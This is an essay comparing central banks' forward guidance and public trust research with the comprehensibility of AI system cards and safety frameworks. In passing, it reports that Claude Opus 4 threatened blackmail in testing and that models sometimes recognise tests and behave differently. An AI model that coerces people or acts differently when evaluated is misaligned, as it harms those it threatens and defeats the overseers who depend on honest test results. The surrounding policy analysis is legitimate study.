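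The experiment also helps explain why Lamla and Vinogradov found so little. Suppose a press conference brings news to an extra 10 percent of the public, and each person lowers their expectation by 0.6 points, as readers of the newspaper article did. The national average would fall by only 0.06 points, which Lamla and Vinogradov could not have detected because their estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points either way. Experiments measure how people react to something they have read, but not how hard it is to get them to read it.

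Even careful readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a central bank's decision. When researchers told American households that the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, they lowered their inflation expectations, although rate cuts normally raise inflation. The households had apparently taken the cut as a sign of economic trouble, since the effect largely disappeared among those who also learned that the disease was less dangerous than they had thought. People who heard about the European Central Bank's emergency bond purchases likewise became more pessimistic about growth.

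Central banks' promises about the future, known as forward guidance, work only over short periods. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* reports an experiment in which more than 25,000 Americans each received one of 22 messages about inflation or interest rates. Information about this year's and next year's interest rates strongly affected their expectations, but information about later years added nothing. Outside experiments, the European Central Bank's forward guidance had a negligible effect on household expectations. AI developers' safety frameworks usually give no dates for their promises.

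### Which messages and messengers reach which people

In one experiment by Francesco D'Acunto and co-authors, households responded more when a central bank told them what it was trying to achieve than when it described the tools it was using. The difference was largest among the least financially sophisticated people. They would therefore probably respond more to a message that the bank wants to protect jobs and keep prices stable than to an account of its bond purchases.

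Other researchers have found that explaining the method can help. Dutch people who learned how the European Central Bank tries to reach its inflation target moved their expectations closer to that target. In another experiment, telling people about the bank's new target had a much stronger effect when researchers also explained the target and what monetary policy does. These results are compatible if people need to know the goal before an explanation of the method can help them.

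Who delivers a central bank's message also affects whether people hear it. D'Acunto, Andreas Fuster and Michael Weber found that women and members of minorities responded more strongly when the message came from a more diverse group of policymakers. Women who had received information from a female official were also more likely to look for information about the Federal Reserve later. But a central bank that uses many speakers risks having them contradict one another, and Blinder warned in 2007 that a bank with too many voices may end up communicating nothing.

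Critics can also influence the public. Between 2017 and 2019 Donald Trump often attacked the Federal Reserve on Twitter, and these tweets drew a larger and more favourable response than his others. When the economist Carola Binder showed people some of these tweets in an experiment, their long-run inflation expectations moved further from the Federal Reserve's target.

Nearly all of these experiments gave people a short text on a screen. The European Central Bank has also studied face-to-face communication. For *Central bank communication with non-experts: insights from a randomized field experiment* (2025), staff from eleven of the bank's departments gave presentations to groups of visitors, and researchers surveyed the visitors. A presentation is closer to a conversation than an online questionnaire is, and visitors can ask about anything they don't understand. But people who visit a central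 bank are already willing to listen to one, so even a large effect on them would not show how to reach the households that heard nothing about the bank's new target.

### What inflation expectations leave out

Inflation expectations are a convenient measure because each answer is a number that researchers can compare with the central bank's target and, later, with actual inflation. The answers are also somewhat related to behaviour. In the Nielsen experiment, people who came to expect higher inflation spent more each month over the next six months, though they bought fewer cars and other expensive goods.

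But the number people give depends heavily on whether researchers ask about "inflation", "prices in general" or "the prices you pay". Being surveyed can also change people's later answers. The median American in Lamla and Vinogradov's surveys expected inflation of 5 percent, while two well-known surveys that question the same people repeatedly averaged 2.6 percent in the same period. Lamla and Vinogradov suspect that being questioned makes people follow the news and correct their estimates.

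The size of an effect also depends on how wrong people were before. Between 2004 and 2015, people in the euro area believed on average that inflation was 9.5 percent, when it was 1.8 percent. Almost any true figure would have moved their beliefs closer to the target, so the improvement would be weak evidence that the central bank had explained itself well.

More importantly for accountability, people can give the right number without understanding monetary policy. Someone who has just read that the target is 2 percent can repeat it while still believing that higher interest rates cause inflation. Conversely, a citizen might read a central bank's statement closely, conclude that its plan will not work and predict inflation of 5 percent. By the usual measure, the communication has failed because this person's expectations are far from the target. But public accountability needs people who understand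 an institution's plan well enough to doubt it.

A better test is whether people know what an institution has promised and can tell whether it has delivered. In a short summary of their survey, Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues suggest that central banks first try to convey three facts: that their main job is to control inflation, that interest rates are their main tool, and that they raise rates to bring inflation down. A voter who knew these facts and saw prices rising quickly while interest rates stayed low would have good reason to ask the central bank for an explanation, even if they could not predict next year's inflation.

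## Whether non-experts can understand AI safety documents

Finding out what an AI developer has promised, and whether it has delivered, takes much more reading than checking on a central bank. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, with an average of about 30,700 words per system card.

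The average of about 30,700 words presumably excludes the shorter documents that developers call model cards, because all 22 documents total only about 475,000 words, or about 21,600 each. At 240 words a minute, a system card of average length takes just over two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 33 hours.

### Why two cards are hard to compare

A person who reads two model cards may still not know which model is safer, because developers often run different tests. Even when they run the same test, they may use different versions, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. Some cards are mainly about capabilities and others about safety, and the number of numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens. xAI did not publish an extensive card for any Grok model until Grok 4.6, in August 2026. *AI Model Cards*, a review of 90 cards from four online repositories,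 found a similarly loose structure and uneven reporting, so the problem extends beyond the largest companies.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is also difficult. Many models now score close to the maximum on older tests, so a gap of a point or two may come from the testing conditions. Developers replace these tests with harder ones, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Inflation figures would be less useful if every retailer compiled its own and changed the basket of goods every few months. Campsie and colleagues add that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic has acknowledged that this can make its results a less reliable guide to real use.

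### Jargon and plain language

Technical wording also makes the documents harder for non-experts to understand. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) gives the example of Meta's July 2024 card for Llama 3.1, which describes an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". Auto-regressive means that the model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost every large language model. The description fits most of Llama's rivals equally well. Experts know they can skip it, but lay readers cannot tell which technical sentences are worth looking up.

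Meta also wrote that it had trained some versions with human feedback to match people's preferences for "helpfulness and safety". These words are easier to understand, but a reader learns little about safety from them without knowing whose preferences Meta used and how the model behaved afterwards.

Brooks and colleagues rewrote the passage for policymakers. Their version explains that the model learns which pieces of text tend to go together, that its data came from the internet, and that a "honed version" uses human feedback. It is much easier to read, but it leaves out how much data was used and, more importantly, any mention of safety. Brooks and colleagues think their version tells policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions, but a policymaker who read only that version would have less reason to ask how Meta had tried to make the model safe.

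Test results require even more background. Suppose a card reports that a model refused 98 percent of harmful requests. To interpret this, a reader would have to know how the testers chose the requests, whether they tried to trick the model, and how the previous model did. In the other 2 percent of cases, the model might have written crude jokes or working instructions for a weapon. If users made a million such requests and the model complied at the same rate, it would comply with 20,000.

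Plain language can also give a false impression. Brooks and colleagues describe the card for a model trained on data from LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images. The card warned that people might see "strongly discomforting and disturbing content", which anyone can understand. But it did not mention a 2023 study that had found child sexual abuse material in LAION's data. People downloaded the model more than a million times in September 2024. Readers would probably have done well on a comprehension test of that warning without knowing what was wrong with the data.

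### What readers could do with a card

A few experiments have measured what people can do after reading a model card or a label. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts for *Interactive Model Cards*. The analysts used AI models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They thought aloud as they read a standard card for a small language model that performed sentiment analysis, classifying sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of them could not work out from the card what the model did. Four thought it sorted text more generally, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right were not confident in their answer.

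Most people would probably have found the card harder than these analysts did. The researchers had turned away 89 applicants who never used such models, and half of the final group used programming tools at least weekly. Even so, one analyst took "bias" as a technical term for a fault in how a model fits its data and did not connect it with discrimination. However, this card was unusually confusing, because the model was adapted from another one and readers had to combine information from two cards.

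In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to holding someone to account. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the American population by age, sex and race. Each participant read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They got a short card about one and a full report about the other, and wrote an email about each. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system, and had to explain why. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

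| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Arguments with report | Arguments with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.61 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 2.95 | 3.26 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.57 | 2.34 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The public and both groups of professionals wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. Members of the public who used the card scored higher on average than either group of professionals did with the report, so the format mattered more than expertise. But the professionals improved more with the card, which widened the gap between them and the public. Simpler documents may therefore not put lay people on equal terms with experts.

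A good email is also imperfect evidence that its writer understood the card. Emails scored higher if they covered risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The card covered these in separate sections, so a writer could do fairly well by repeating what it said. Repeating the card may be enough for a customer who wants to complain to a supermarket, but it would not help much in deciding whether a developer's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low.

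People can make good use of a single number, such as an AI system's accuracy, but system cards have no equivalent score for safety. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Those who could see each system's accuracy were much better at avoiding the poor ones, although this helped less when poor systems were common. One group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which gave them all the information they needed. They avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions, even though the systems they chose were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they lost about 20 percent compared with delegating every decision. They understood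 the scores well enough to choose between systems, but either did not trust the best ones or preferred to decide for themselves.

### What readers thought they understood

Asking people whether they understood a document is easier than testing them on it, but less reliable. Many people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

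*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), a study by a team mostly from the Mayo Clinic, surveyed 340 American patients about labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient rated four labels. In 84.2 percent of the ratings, patients agreed that the label was easy to understand, but the survey did not test whether they had understood it. More than three quarters of the patients had at least a bachelor's degree, so a typical group of Americans might have found the labels harder to understand.

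The patients also chose between pairs of labels, and their choices suggest that some understood the labels better than others. A high accuracy figure, rather than a low one, made patients with high health literacy 22 percentage points more likely to trust the device, but those with low health literacy only 11 points more likely. The patients with low health literacy may have cared less about accuracy, or many of them may not have understood the figures.

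Across all the patients, learning that a regulator had approved the device raised trust by about 19 points. Learning that researchers had tested it on outside data, not just the developer's own, raised trust by only about 3 points, although a statistician would consider such testing very important. The patients seem to have relied more on official approval than on the details of the testing. If readers of AI disclosures do the same, a clear statement of who checked a model may be more useful to them than a simpler explanation of the tests.

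The analysts in Crisan's study also tried a new kind of card, which highlighted the model's purpose and defined technical terms. It let them type in a sentence, see how the model classified it and disagree with the result. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand. But they all saw it after working through the standard card and watching a demonstration, so it may have seemed easier partly because they were more familiar with the subject by then.

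*Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023) tested short and long versions of a model card on non-experts. According to Bogucka and colleagues, readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. In Bogucka's own experiment, one software developer worried that a simple card meant "there may be something missing in the big picture". A company that mainly wants to look responsible may therefore have a reason to publish a long card even if few people can follow it.

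### The missing experiment

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which members of the public read a frontier developer's system card and answered questions about it. Researchers have mostly tested people on short documents about systems with one job, such as reading number plates or detecting an irregular heartbeat. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its card may cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model deceives its testers. People would probably understand less of such a card. They might still understand a summary of a few pages, which may be all a voter needs.

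None of these experiments used a safety framework either. Frameworks make conditional promises in fairly ordinary words, so they are difficult for a different reason. OpenAI, for example, promises to put sufficient safeguards on any model that could give meaningful help with biological threats. Most adults could repeat that promise, but few could say how much help is meaningful or which safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI decides both.

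The experiments on the Bank of England's summaries would be a good template for testing whether non-experts understand these documents. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the full card, the developer's summary or a news story. They could then ask what dangers the developer had found, what it had promised to do about them and whether anyone outside the company had checked. They could also show people the previous model's card and a copy of the new one with an important test removed, to see who noticed.

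Bogucka and colleagues paid their participants about $12 an hour. At that rate, paying 500 people to spend three hours each on such an experiment would cost about $18,000, which any frontier developer could afford. In medicine, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues have already argued in *npj Digital Medicine* that cards and labels for health AI need user testing and should link to more detailed information.

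### People who explain the cards

Most people who learn anything from a system card will learn it secondhand. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, writes detailed reviews of individual cards, which Campsie and colleagues note are often as long as a book. The reviews don't save readers time, but they explain what the evidence supports and where it is weak. They best suit people who already follow AI closely, some of whom can pass on the main points to others.

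A 600-word news story is about 2 percent of the length of an average system card, so a reporter can cover only one or two findings. Many stories about Claude Opus 4 focused on its threats of blackmail. A dramatic incident makes a better story than a small decline in a score, even if the decline affects more people. Reporters can also easily leave out how testers set up such an incident, and without those details readers may think it happened to a real customer.

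The shortest versions are in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns the documentation for 28 models into Pokémon-style trading cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words. The trading card shows a "CAP" score of 99, presumably for capability, a score of 99.9 on a test of interactive reasoning, and a note that Astra left a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes. Readers can compare two of these cards in seconds and look for gaps in what developers report. But the format encourages them to compare scores that may come from quite different tests, for the reasons Campsie and colleagues give.

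Each of these shorter versions leaves out qualifications that an expert would want, and a lay reader can't tell which ones are missing. But a good intermediary also adds what the developer left out. Readers of a simpler version of OpenAI's o1 card, for example, would not have learned about the mismatched results that Mowshowitz noticed.

Perhaps, therefore, developers should not write the simple version, or at least not the only one. Brooks and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to design a plain-language card for policymakers that companies could adopt voluntarily. It would cover a model's purpose, data, performance, known risks and likely effects on society. The agency would publicly recognise companies that produced good cards, which Brooks and colleagues expect would give them a reputation for responsible AI. Busy legislators might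 find the card very useful. But each company would choose which risks to mention, and it could earn the recognition by describing poor safety work well.

Readers can also give a system card to a chatbot and ask it questions, since current models can process a document of that length at once. The chatbot can explain jargon as often as needed and focus on whatever the reader cares about. But it may make mistakes that a lay reader would not notice, and it may be made by the same company that published the card.

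People also have to know what to ask. Before interviewing the analysts, Crisan and colleagues showed model cards to ten experts, and one said that people without training in machine learning often don't know which questions to ask about a model. Someone who asks a chatbot only for a summary will probably get the points that the developer chose to emphasise. They would learn more by also uploading the previous model's card, asking which tests are missing from the new one, and checking the answer against both documents.

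## Whether explaining earns trust and what missed promises cost

Most people will never check whether an institution keeps its promises, so they decide whether to trust it. According to Ehrmann's *Trust in central banks*, a review of the research, former members of the European Central Bank's rate-setting council ranked credibility and trust as the most important aim of communication.

An institution benefits from being trusted even when it doesn't deserve to be, but the public benefits only from warranted trust, which matches how likely the institution is to keep its word. Suppose one AI developer keeps 90 percent of its safety promises and another keeps 30 percent, but people can't tell them apart and give each a 50 percent chance of keeping the next one.

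| | Careful developer | Careless developer | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of keeping a promise | 90% | 30% | | |
| Public's first estimate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| After both run reassuring campaigns | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30 points |
| After both publish records that outsiders can check | 80% | 40% | 60% | 10 points |

The campaigns raise trust the most, but people judge the two companies no more accurately than before. A survey that measured only trust in AI developers would make the campaigns look like the bigger success.

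Real surveys have this weakness. A study of the European Central Bank's first twelve years found that people trusted it more when the economy grew and less when unemployment or government debt rose. After accounting for those conditions, the study found no link between trust and how far inflation was from the bank's target, even though inflation is the bank's responsibility. Inflation stayed fairly close to the target in those years, so people had little to react to. But in a later Dutch survey, most people thought keeping prices stable was the government's job.

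Trust can also protect an institution from questions. In May 1974 Helmut Schmidt, who was about to become West German chancellor, warned his party in a confidential report that it could not gain from a public quarrel with the central bank, because voters would side with the bank. Central bankers value this protection because politicians usually want lower interest rates than they do. An AI developer would benefit from the same protection even if it had done nothing to earn it.

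### Experiments on explanation and trust

In July 2021 the European Central Bank replaced its aim of inflation "below but close to two percent" with a 2 percent target, and said inflation below the target was as undesirable as inflation above it. Few households noticed the change, so researchers could test how people would react to learning about it. In *Credibility Gains from Communicating with the Public*, Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny (2023) surveyed about 10,000 people in six countries that September, asking how likely the bank was to maintain price stability over the next three years.

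One randomly chosen group read nothing first. A second read a short description of the target. The other three read the description and a different further passage each, about the target's purpose, the bank's plans on climate change, or its plan to count more housing costs in inflation. The passage about the target's purpose explained that a 2 percent target gives the bank room to support growth and jobs in bad times, such as the pandemic, and that inflation might then be moderately above target for a "transitory" period.

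People who had read nothing put the probability of price stability at 43 percent on average. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points, for each other group. Changes in brackets are too small to distinguish from chance.

| What people read | Everyone | More financially literate | Less financially literate | Everyone, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | +2.1 | +3.3 | (+0.6) | (−0.4) |
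| Target and its purpose | +4.7 | +4.9 | +4.1 | +1.8 |
| Target and climate plans | +2.6 | +4.1 | (+0.7) | (+0.5) |
| Target and housing costs | +2.3 | +2.4 | +2.1 | (+1.3) |

Explaining the purpose of the target more than doubled the effect of announcing it, and mattered most for people who knew little about finance. Mentioning climate change and housing costs added almost nothing, even though citizens had raised both at the bank's own listening events. The gains were modest. Even people who read the explanation thought, on average, that the bank was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. They were also no more likely to come across news about the bank in the following months.

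Whether the extra trust was warranted depends on how people understood "price stability", which Ehrmann and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Euro area inflation was 3.4 percent when people read the explanation, 7.4 percent six months later, and above 10 percent by October 2022. The explanation had therefore made people more confident in the bank, and in their own inflation forecasts, shortly before the bank missed its target by a wide margin. However, inflation was back below 2 percent by September 2024, so someone who took the question to be about where inflation would end up had good reason to trust the bank.

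The experiment also had no group that read a fluent explanation of an unsound policy, so the 4.7-point rise in confidence may have come from being given reasons, whether or not they were good. This matters at least as much for system cards, because AI developers write their own explanations.

The evidence that simpler wording earns trust is weaker. For *Central bank communication and trust*, Mochhoury recruited 134 students at the Sorbonne in April 2021, of whom 81 studied economics and 53 studied law, social sciences or philosophy. Each student read either a European Central Bank press release about its pandemic bond purchases or the bank's own simplified version, which was about a third shorter and used "we" instead of "the Governing Council".

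Among the 53 non-economists, the simplified version raised trust by 0.6 points on a scale from 3 to 12, a result that barely passes the loosest usual test of statistical significance. It had no effect on the students as a whole. Mochhoury's abstract describes greater trust among "the general public", but 53 students at one university are weak evidence for that claim. About 40 percent of those who started the survey did not finish it, and more dropped out when given the technical text.

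The non-economists' trust rose along with their knowledge. They scored about 0.4 points higher out of 2 on questions about the bond purchases. The economists felt they had understood the simplified version better but scored no higher on the same questions, perhaps because most already knew the answers. They were also slightly less likely to say this version had improved their view of the bank.

### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

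In these experiments, people responded to a bank's account of its plans. People can later compare forward guidance with events, and three central banks have had trouble with it.

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment fell from 7.8 percent to 7 percent. Its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) set out three "knockouts", any of which would end the commitment. One was a forecast of inflation at 2.5 percent or more 18 to 24 months ahead. The others concerned the public's inflation expectations and the stability of the financial system.

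The Bank of England would not have to do anything if unemployment fell to 7 percent. *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee*, from the government's official forecaster, the OBR, explained that the figure was a threshold, not a trigger. But people choosing a mortgage want to know when rates will rise, and newspapers turned the condition into a date. One headline read *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, though the article listed the conditions and calculated that the economy would need about 750,000 more jobs.

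The OBR expected unemployment to fall to 7 percent in the second quarter of 2015. It fell to that level in early 2014, and the Bank had already replaced the guidance that February with a vaguer description of how it would set interest rates. That summer the Governor, Mark Carney, hinted that rates might rise sooner than investors expected, but they didn't. A member of Parliament compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The Bank didn't raise rates until November 2017.

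So the Bank kept its literal promise, and a borrower who relied on the headline was not harmed. But the forecast behind the promise was badly wrong, and it would have misled even people who understood the conditions perfectly. Apparently nobody has studied how the episode affected public trust.

### Australia's promise about 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia made a similar mistake in the other direction, and it hurt borrowers. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the bank said it would not raise rates until it was confident that inflation would stay between 2 and 3 percent. By November it also said it did not expect to raise them for at least three years. In February 2021 it said it did not expect to meet its conditions "until 2024 at the earliest".

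A second policy made the date look firmer. The bank was holding the interest rate on three-year government bonds close to zero, and from late 2020 its target was a bond that matured in April 2024. If it had dropped the date from its statements, investors would have doubted that it meant to keep the bond target. It abandoned the target in November 2021, after inflation came in higher than expected. In May 2022 it began raising its main rate, which went from 0.1 to 2.85 percent in just over six months. That increase adds 13,750 Australian dollars a year in interest to a 500,000-dollar variable-rate mortgage if the lender passes on all of it.

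The bank could fairly say that it had never promised anything about 2024. It had committed to wait for inflation, which had now arrived, and the year was only a forecast of when that would happen. But few people had understood it that way. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that the date had come to dominate media and market commentary. The date was easy to understand, but few people could have said what would make inflation "sustainably" within the target range. The bank's attempts to explain that condition made matters worse, because it said so much about wages as a clue to future inflation that many commentators thought it had adopted a wage target.

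In its review, the bank acknowledged that many people had taken the guidance as "a promise" and that this had led to "considerable reputational damage", according to a passage quoted by the news service MNI. The governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had relied on the guidance when they borrowed. He explained that the bank had been facing forecasts of 15 percent unemployment and wanted people to know that rates would stay low. But InvestorDaily pointed out that unemployment was down to 5.8 percent in the month when the bank first named 2024. The bank could not have seen that figure yet in early February, but it repeated the date in May and July.

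The mistake may still have been damaging trust in the bank in August 2024, when Lowe's successor, Michele Bullock, said that a near-term rate cut did not fit the board's thinking. Investors were betting on a cut by the end of the year, and Garaca Djurdjevic (2024), in *Markets sceptical as RBA reintroduced forward guidance*, reported that the market distrusted her message. This time the guidance was right, since the bank did not cut rates until February 2025. Investors may have had a gloomier view of the economy, but if they were remembering 2021, the earlier missed promise had made accurate guidance less useful.

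### The Federal Reserve and "transitory" inflation

From April 2021 the Federal Reserve's policy statements attributed rising prices largely to "transitory" factors. On November 30 Jerome Powell, then its chair, told Congress it was time to retire the word. He explained that many people took it to mean short-lived, while the Federal Reserve had meant that the price rises would not leave inflation permanently higher. As in Australia, the public had understood the statement to be about timing. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent that June.

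"Transitory" was a forecast, but the Federal Reserve had also made a conditional promise. Since September 2020 it had said that it would keep rates near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to go somewhat higher. In early 2021 its typical policymaker expected no increase until after 2023. Inflation passed 2 percent that spring, well before employment recovered, so the promise gave officials a reason to wait. In 2026 the economists Christina and David Romer concluded that forward guidance "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". If they are right, the Federal Reserve harmed Americans by keeping its promise for too long.

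### What happened to trust afterwards

The Bank of England regularly asks people whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In the early 2000s, the satisfied outnumbered the dissatisfied by 40 to 50 percentage points. By the third quarter of 2023, the dissatisfied were ahead by 20 points.

Surveys in the euro area disagree about whether trust fell during the inflation surge. It barely changed in a long-running European Commission poll, but fell in the European Central Bank's own survey and in one of Dutch households. In the Commission's poll, trust had fallen much further after the financial and debt crises, and it has never fully recovered. Ehrmann concludes that trust is "more easily lost than gained".

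None of these surveys can separate the effect of a broken promise from the effect of high food and fuel prices. A fall in trust may also be the right response. People who trusted a central bank less after it missed its target by eight percentage points had learned something about it, and its press office would not have helped them by persuading them to trust it again.

Admitting a mistake seems to help somewhat. Ehrmann cites research by McMahon and Rholes, who found that a central bank's past forecasting errors reduced its credibility and that explaining the errors undid part of the damage. The European Central Bank has published detailed analyses of why its inflation forecasts went wrong. But when Alan Blinder asked central bank governors what builds credibility, they ranked a history of keeping one's word first.

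### Publishing alternatives or saying less

Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, thinks the problem is publishing only a single forecast. In May 2025 he proposed that the Fed release its staff's main forecast with several alternative scenarios, and show how interest rates might respond in each. The staff already write such scenarios for policymakers, but the public sees them only after about five years. He made a similar recommendation to the Bank of England in 2024.

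In early 2021, for example, the main forecast might have shown inflation fading and rates staying near zero through 2023. An alternative might have shown inflation staying at 5 percent and rates rising quickly in 2022. A family who saw both would have understood that cheap borrowing depended on inflation, without working out what "sustainably" meant. The Reserve Bank of Australia also concluded that it should use scenarios if it ever gives strong guidance again. But reporters would probably print the main forecast and leave out the rest.

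Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, prefers to say less about future policy. At his first meeting in June, the committee removed wording from its statement that might have hinted at rate cuts, according to Banking Dive. In his August 28 speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) accepted that forward guidance had been essential in the 2008 crisis but argued that it had "overstayed its welcome".

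He had three main objections. Officials who partly commit to a path for interest rates are less free to change course when the facts change. Investors who rely on the central bank's guidance stop forming their own views, so officials who look to market prices for information find their own opinions reflected there, which he called a "hall-of-mirrors problem". And when the resulting mistakes cause inflation or job losses, people without financial assets suffer most. He also declined to publish a rule for how he would respond to new data, because he did not think economists understood the economy well enough to write one.

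Investors kept looking for hints anyway. The day before the speech, Axios' *Fed's Warsh under pressure to clarify message* (2026) described nervous markets and intense pressure on Warsh to be clearer. He then said that the Federal Reserve would have "work to do" if prices kept rising, and the odds of a September rate increase jumped. Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh’s Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026) reported that analysts at the bank ING wrote that his words "smacked of forward guidance".

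Warsh argued that a central bank that says less can still be accountable to the public, because people can judge it by whether it delivers stable prices and high employment. This is a serious point, since official figures come out every month whether or not he explains himself. But results arrive late, so people who hear nothing about the bank's plans can object only after the harm is done. By the time of his speech, inflation had been above the 2 percent target for 65 months.

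### Conditional promises about AI

Safety frameworks have the same form as the Bank of England's guidance: if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. The Bank did not measure unemployment itself, but developers mostly judge for themselves whether the condition has been met. Frameworks usually give no dates, so developers avoid the kind of embarrassment Australia faced. Readers can still mistake wording that lets a company change its mind for a firm promise. People who relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause development learned this when the company dropped it.

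A developer could apply Bernanke's remedy fairly easily by describing what it would do if its tests were inconclusive, its safeguards were late, or a rival released a dangerous model first. Warsh's remedy would not transfer easily, because AI safety has no equivalent of the monthly inflation figure and the first clear result might be a disaster.

### Trust in AI companies

A Pew Research Center report from April 2025 found that more than half of American adults, and more than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts could understand a system card far better than the public could, so lack of understanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the distrust. Pew collected the answers in 2024, before any state required safety disclosures, so they provide a baseline for later polls but no evidence about whether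 the new laws have changed anyone's mind.

Most experiments on AI and disclosure have studied disclosures other than those made by frontier developers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues showed a few dozen people news articles with no statement about the use of AI, a one-line statement, or a detailed account of what the AI had done. Only the detailed account reduced readers' trust in the articles and their willingness to subscribe. Readers checked the sources more often with either kind of statement, and most said they preferred the detailed one.

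Warranted trust requires readers to check sources, and they may have been right to be more careful with an article that AI had helped write. A newspaper might still see their caution as a reason to disclose less.

The experiment is only an indirect guide to how people would react to a system card. Readers learn from a label on an article that a newspaper used AI, which many of them dislike in itself, whereas chatbot users already know they are using AI. Readers of a labeled article can also judge the writing and follow up the sources. Most readers of a system card cannot check the tests it describes, so they would have to rely on other cues, as the patients in the smartwatch study relied on official approval.

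A closer test would give people real disclosures from two developers, one with a record of keeping its commitments and one without, with the names hidden. If readers trusted both equally, the disclosures would have earned the companies some goodwill without helping readers decide which one deserved it.

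## How disclosure can backfire

Some disclosures do no good because nobody reads or understands them. Economists and psychologists have also found that accurate information can leave people worse off, because of how readers respond to it or because the people disclosing it change their behaviour. Most of this research studies central banks or laboratory games, but AI developers face similar incentives.

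### When everyone follows the same signal

Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that better public information can make a group's decisions worse even if everyone is rational. Their argument applies to people who want to be right but also want to do what others are doing. An investor, for example, cares both what a share is worth and what other investors will pay for it. A hospital choosing an AI model wants an accurate one, but may also want the one other hospitals use, because new staff will already know it.

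In the model, each person learns about the truth from a public signal that everyone sees, such as a central bank's forecast, and a private signal whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The public signal has precision a and each private signal has precision b, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. The importance of matching other people is r, which lies between 0 and 1.

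Someone who cared only about being right would give the public signal a weight of a ÷ (a + b). Someone who also wants to match others will rely on it more, because everyone else has seen it too. Suppose that everyone gives their private signal a weight of k and the public signal a weight of 1 − k. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average action is k times the truth plus 1 − k times the public signal. Each person's best action is 1 − r times their estimate of the truth plus r times their estimate of that average. This action puts the following weight on the private signal, which must equal k:

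k = (1 − r + rk) × b ÷ (a + b)

Solving for k gives:

k = b(1 − r) ÷ [a + b(1 − r)]

People therefore treat their private signal as if its precision were only b(1 − r). The average squared distance between their actions and the truth is k² ÷ b from private errors plus (1 − k)² ÷ a from the public error, or:

loss = [a + b(1 − r)²] ÷ [a + b(1 − r)]²

The loss does not include success at matching others because Morris and Shin assume that one person's gain from matching comes at another's expense. The table shows the results for r = 0.75 and b = 20.

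| Public precision (a) | Weight people give the public signal | Weight if they cared only about being right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 29% | 9% | 0.0663 |
| 2.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.0667 |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 0.0500 |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.0340 |

Doubling the precision of the public signal, a, from 1 to 2 raises the loss from 0.0625 to about 0.0663. People rely on the signal so much more that its errors do more damage in total.

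The economist Lars Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the algebra but argued that it favours transparency. More precise public information does harm only if a ÷ b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than one eighth. Even at the value of r in the example above, where harm is most likely, the public signal's typical error has to be nearly three times as large as an individual's before more precision does harm. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any household or firm. If the two signals are equally precise, as in the last row of the table, publishing is better than saying nothing.

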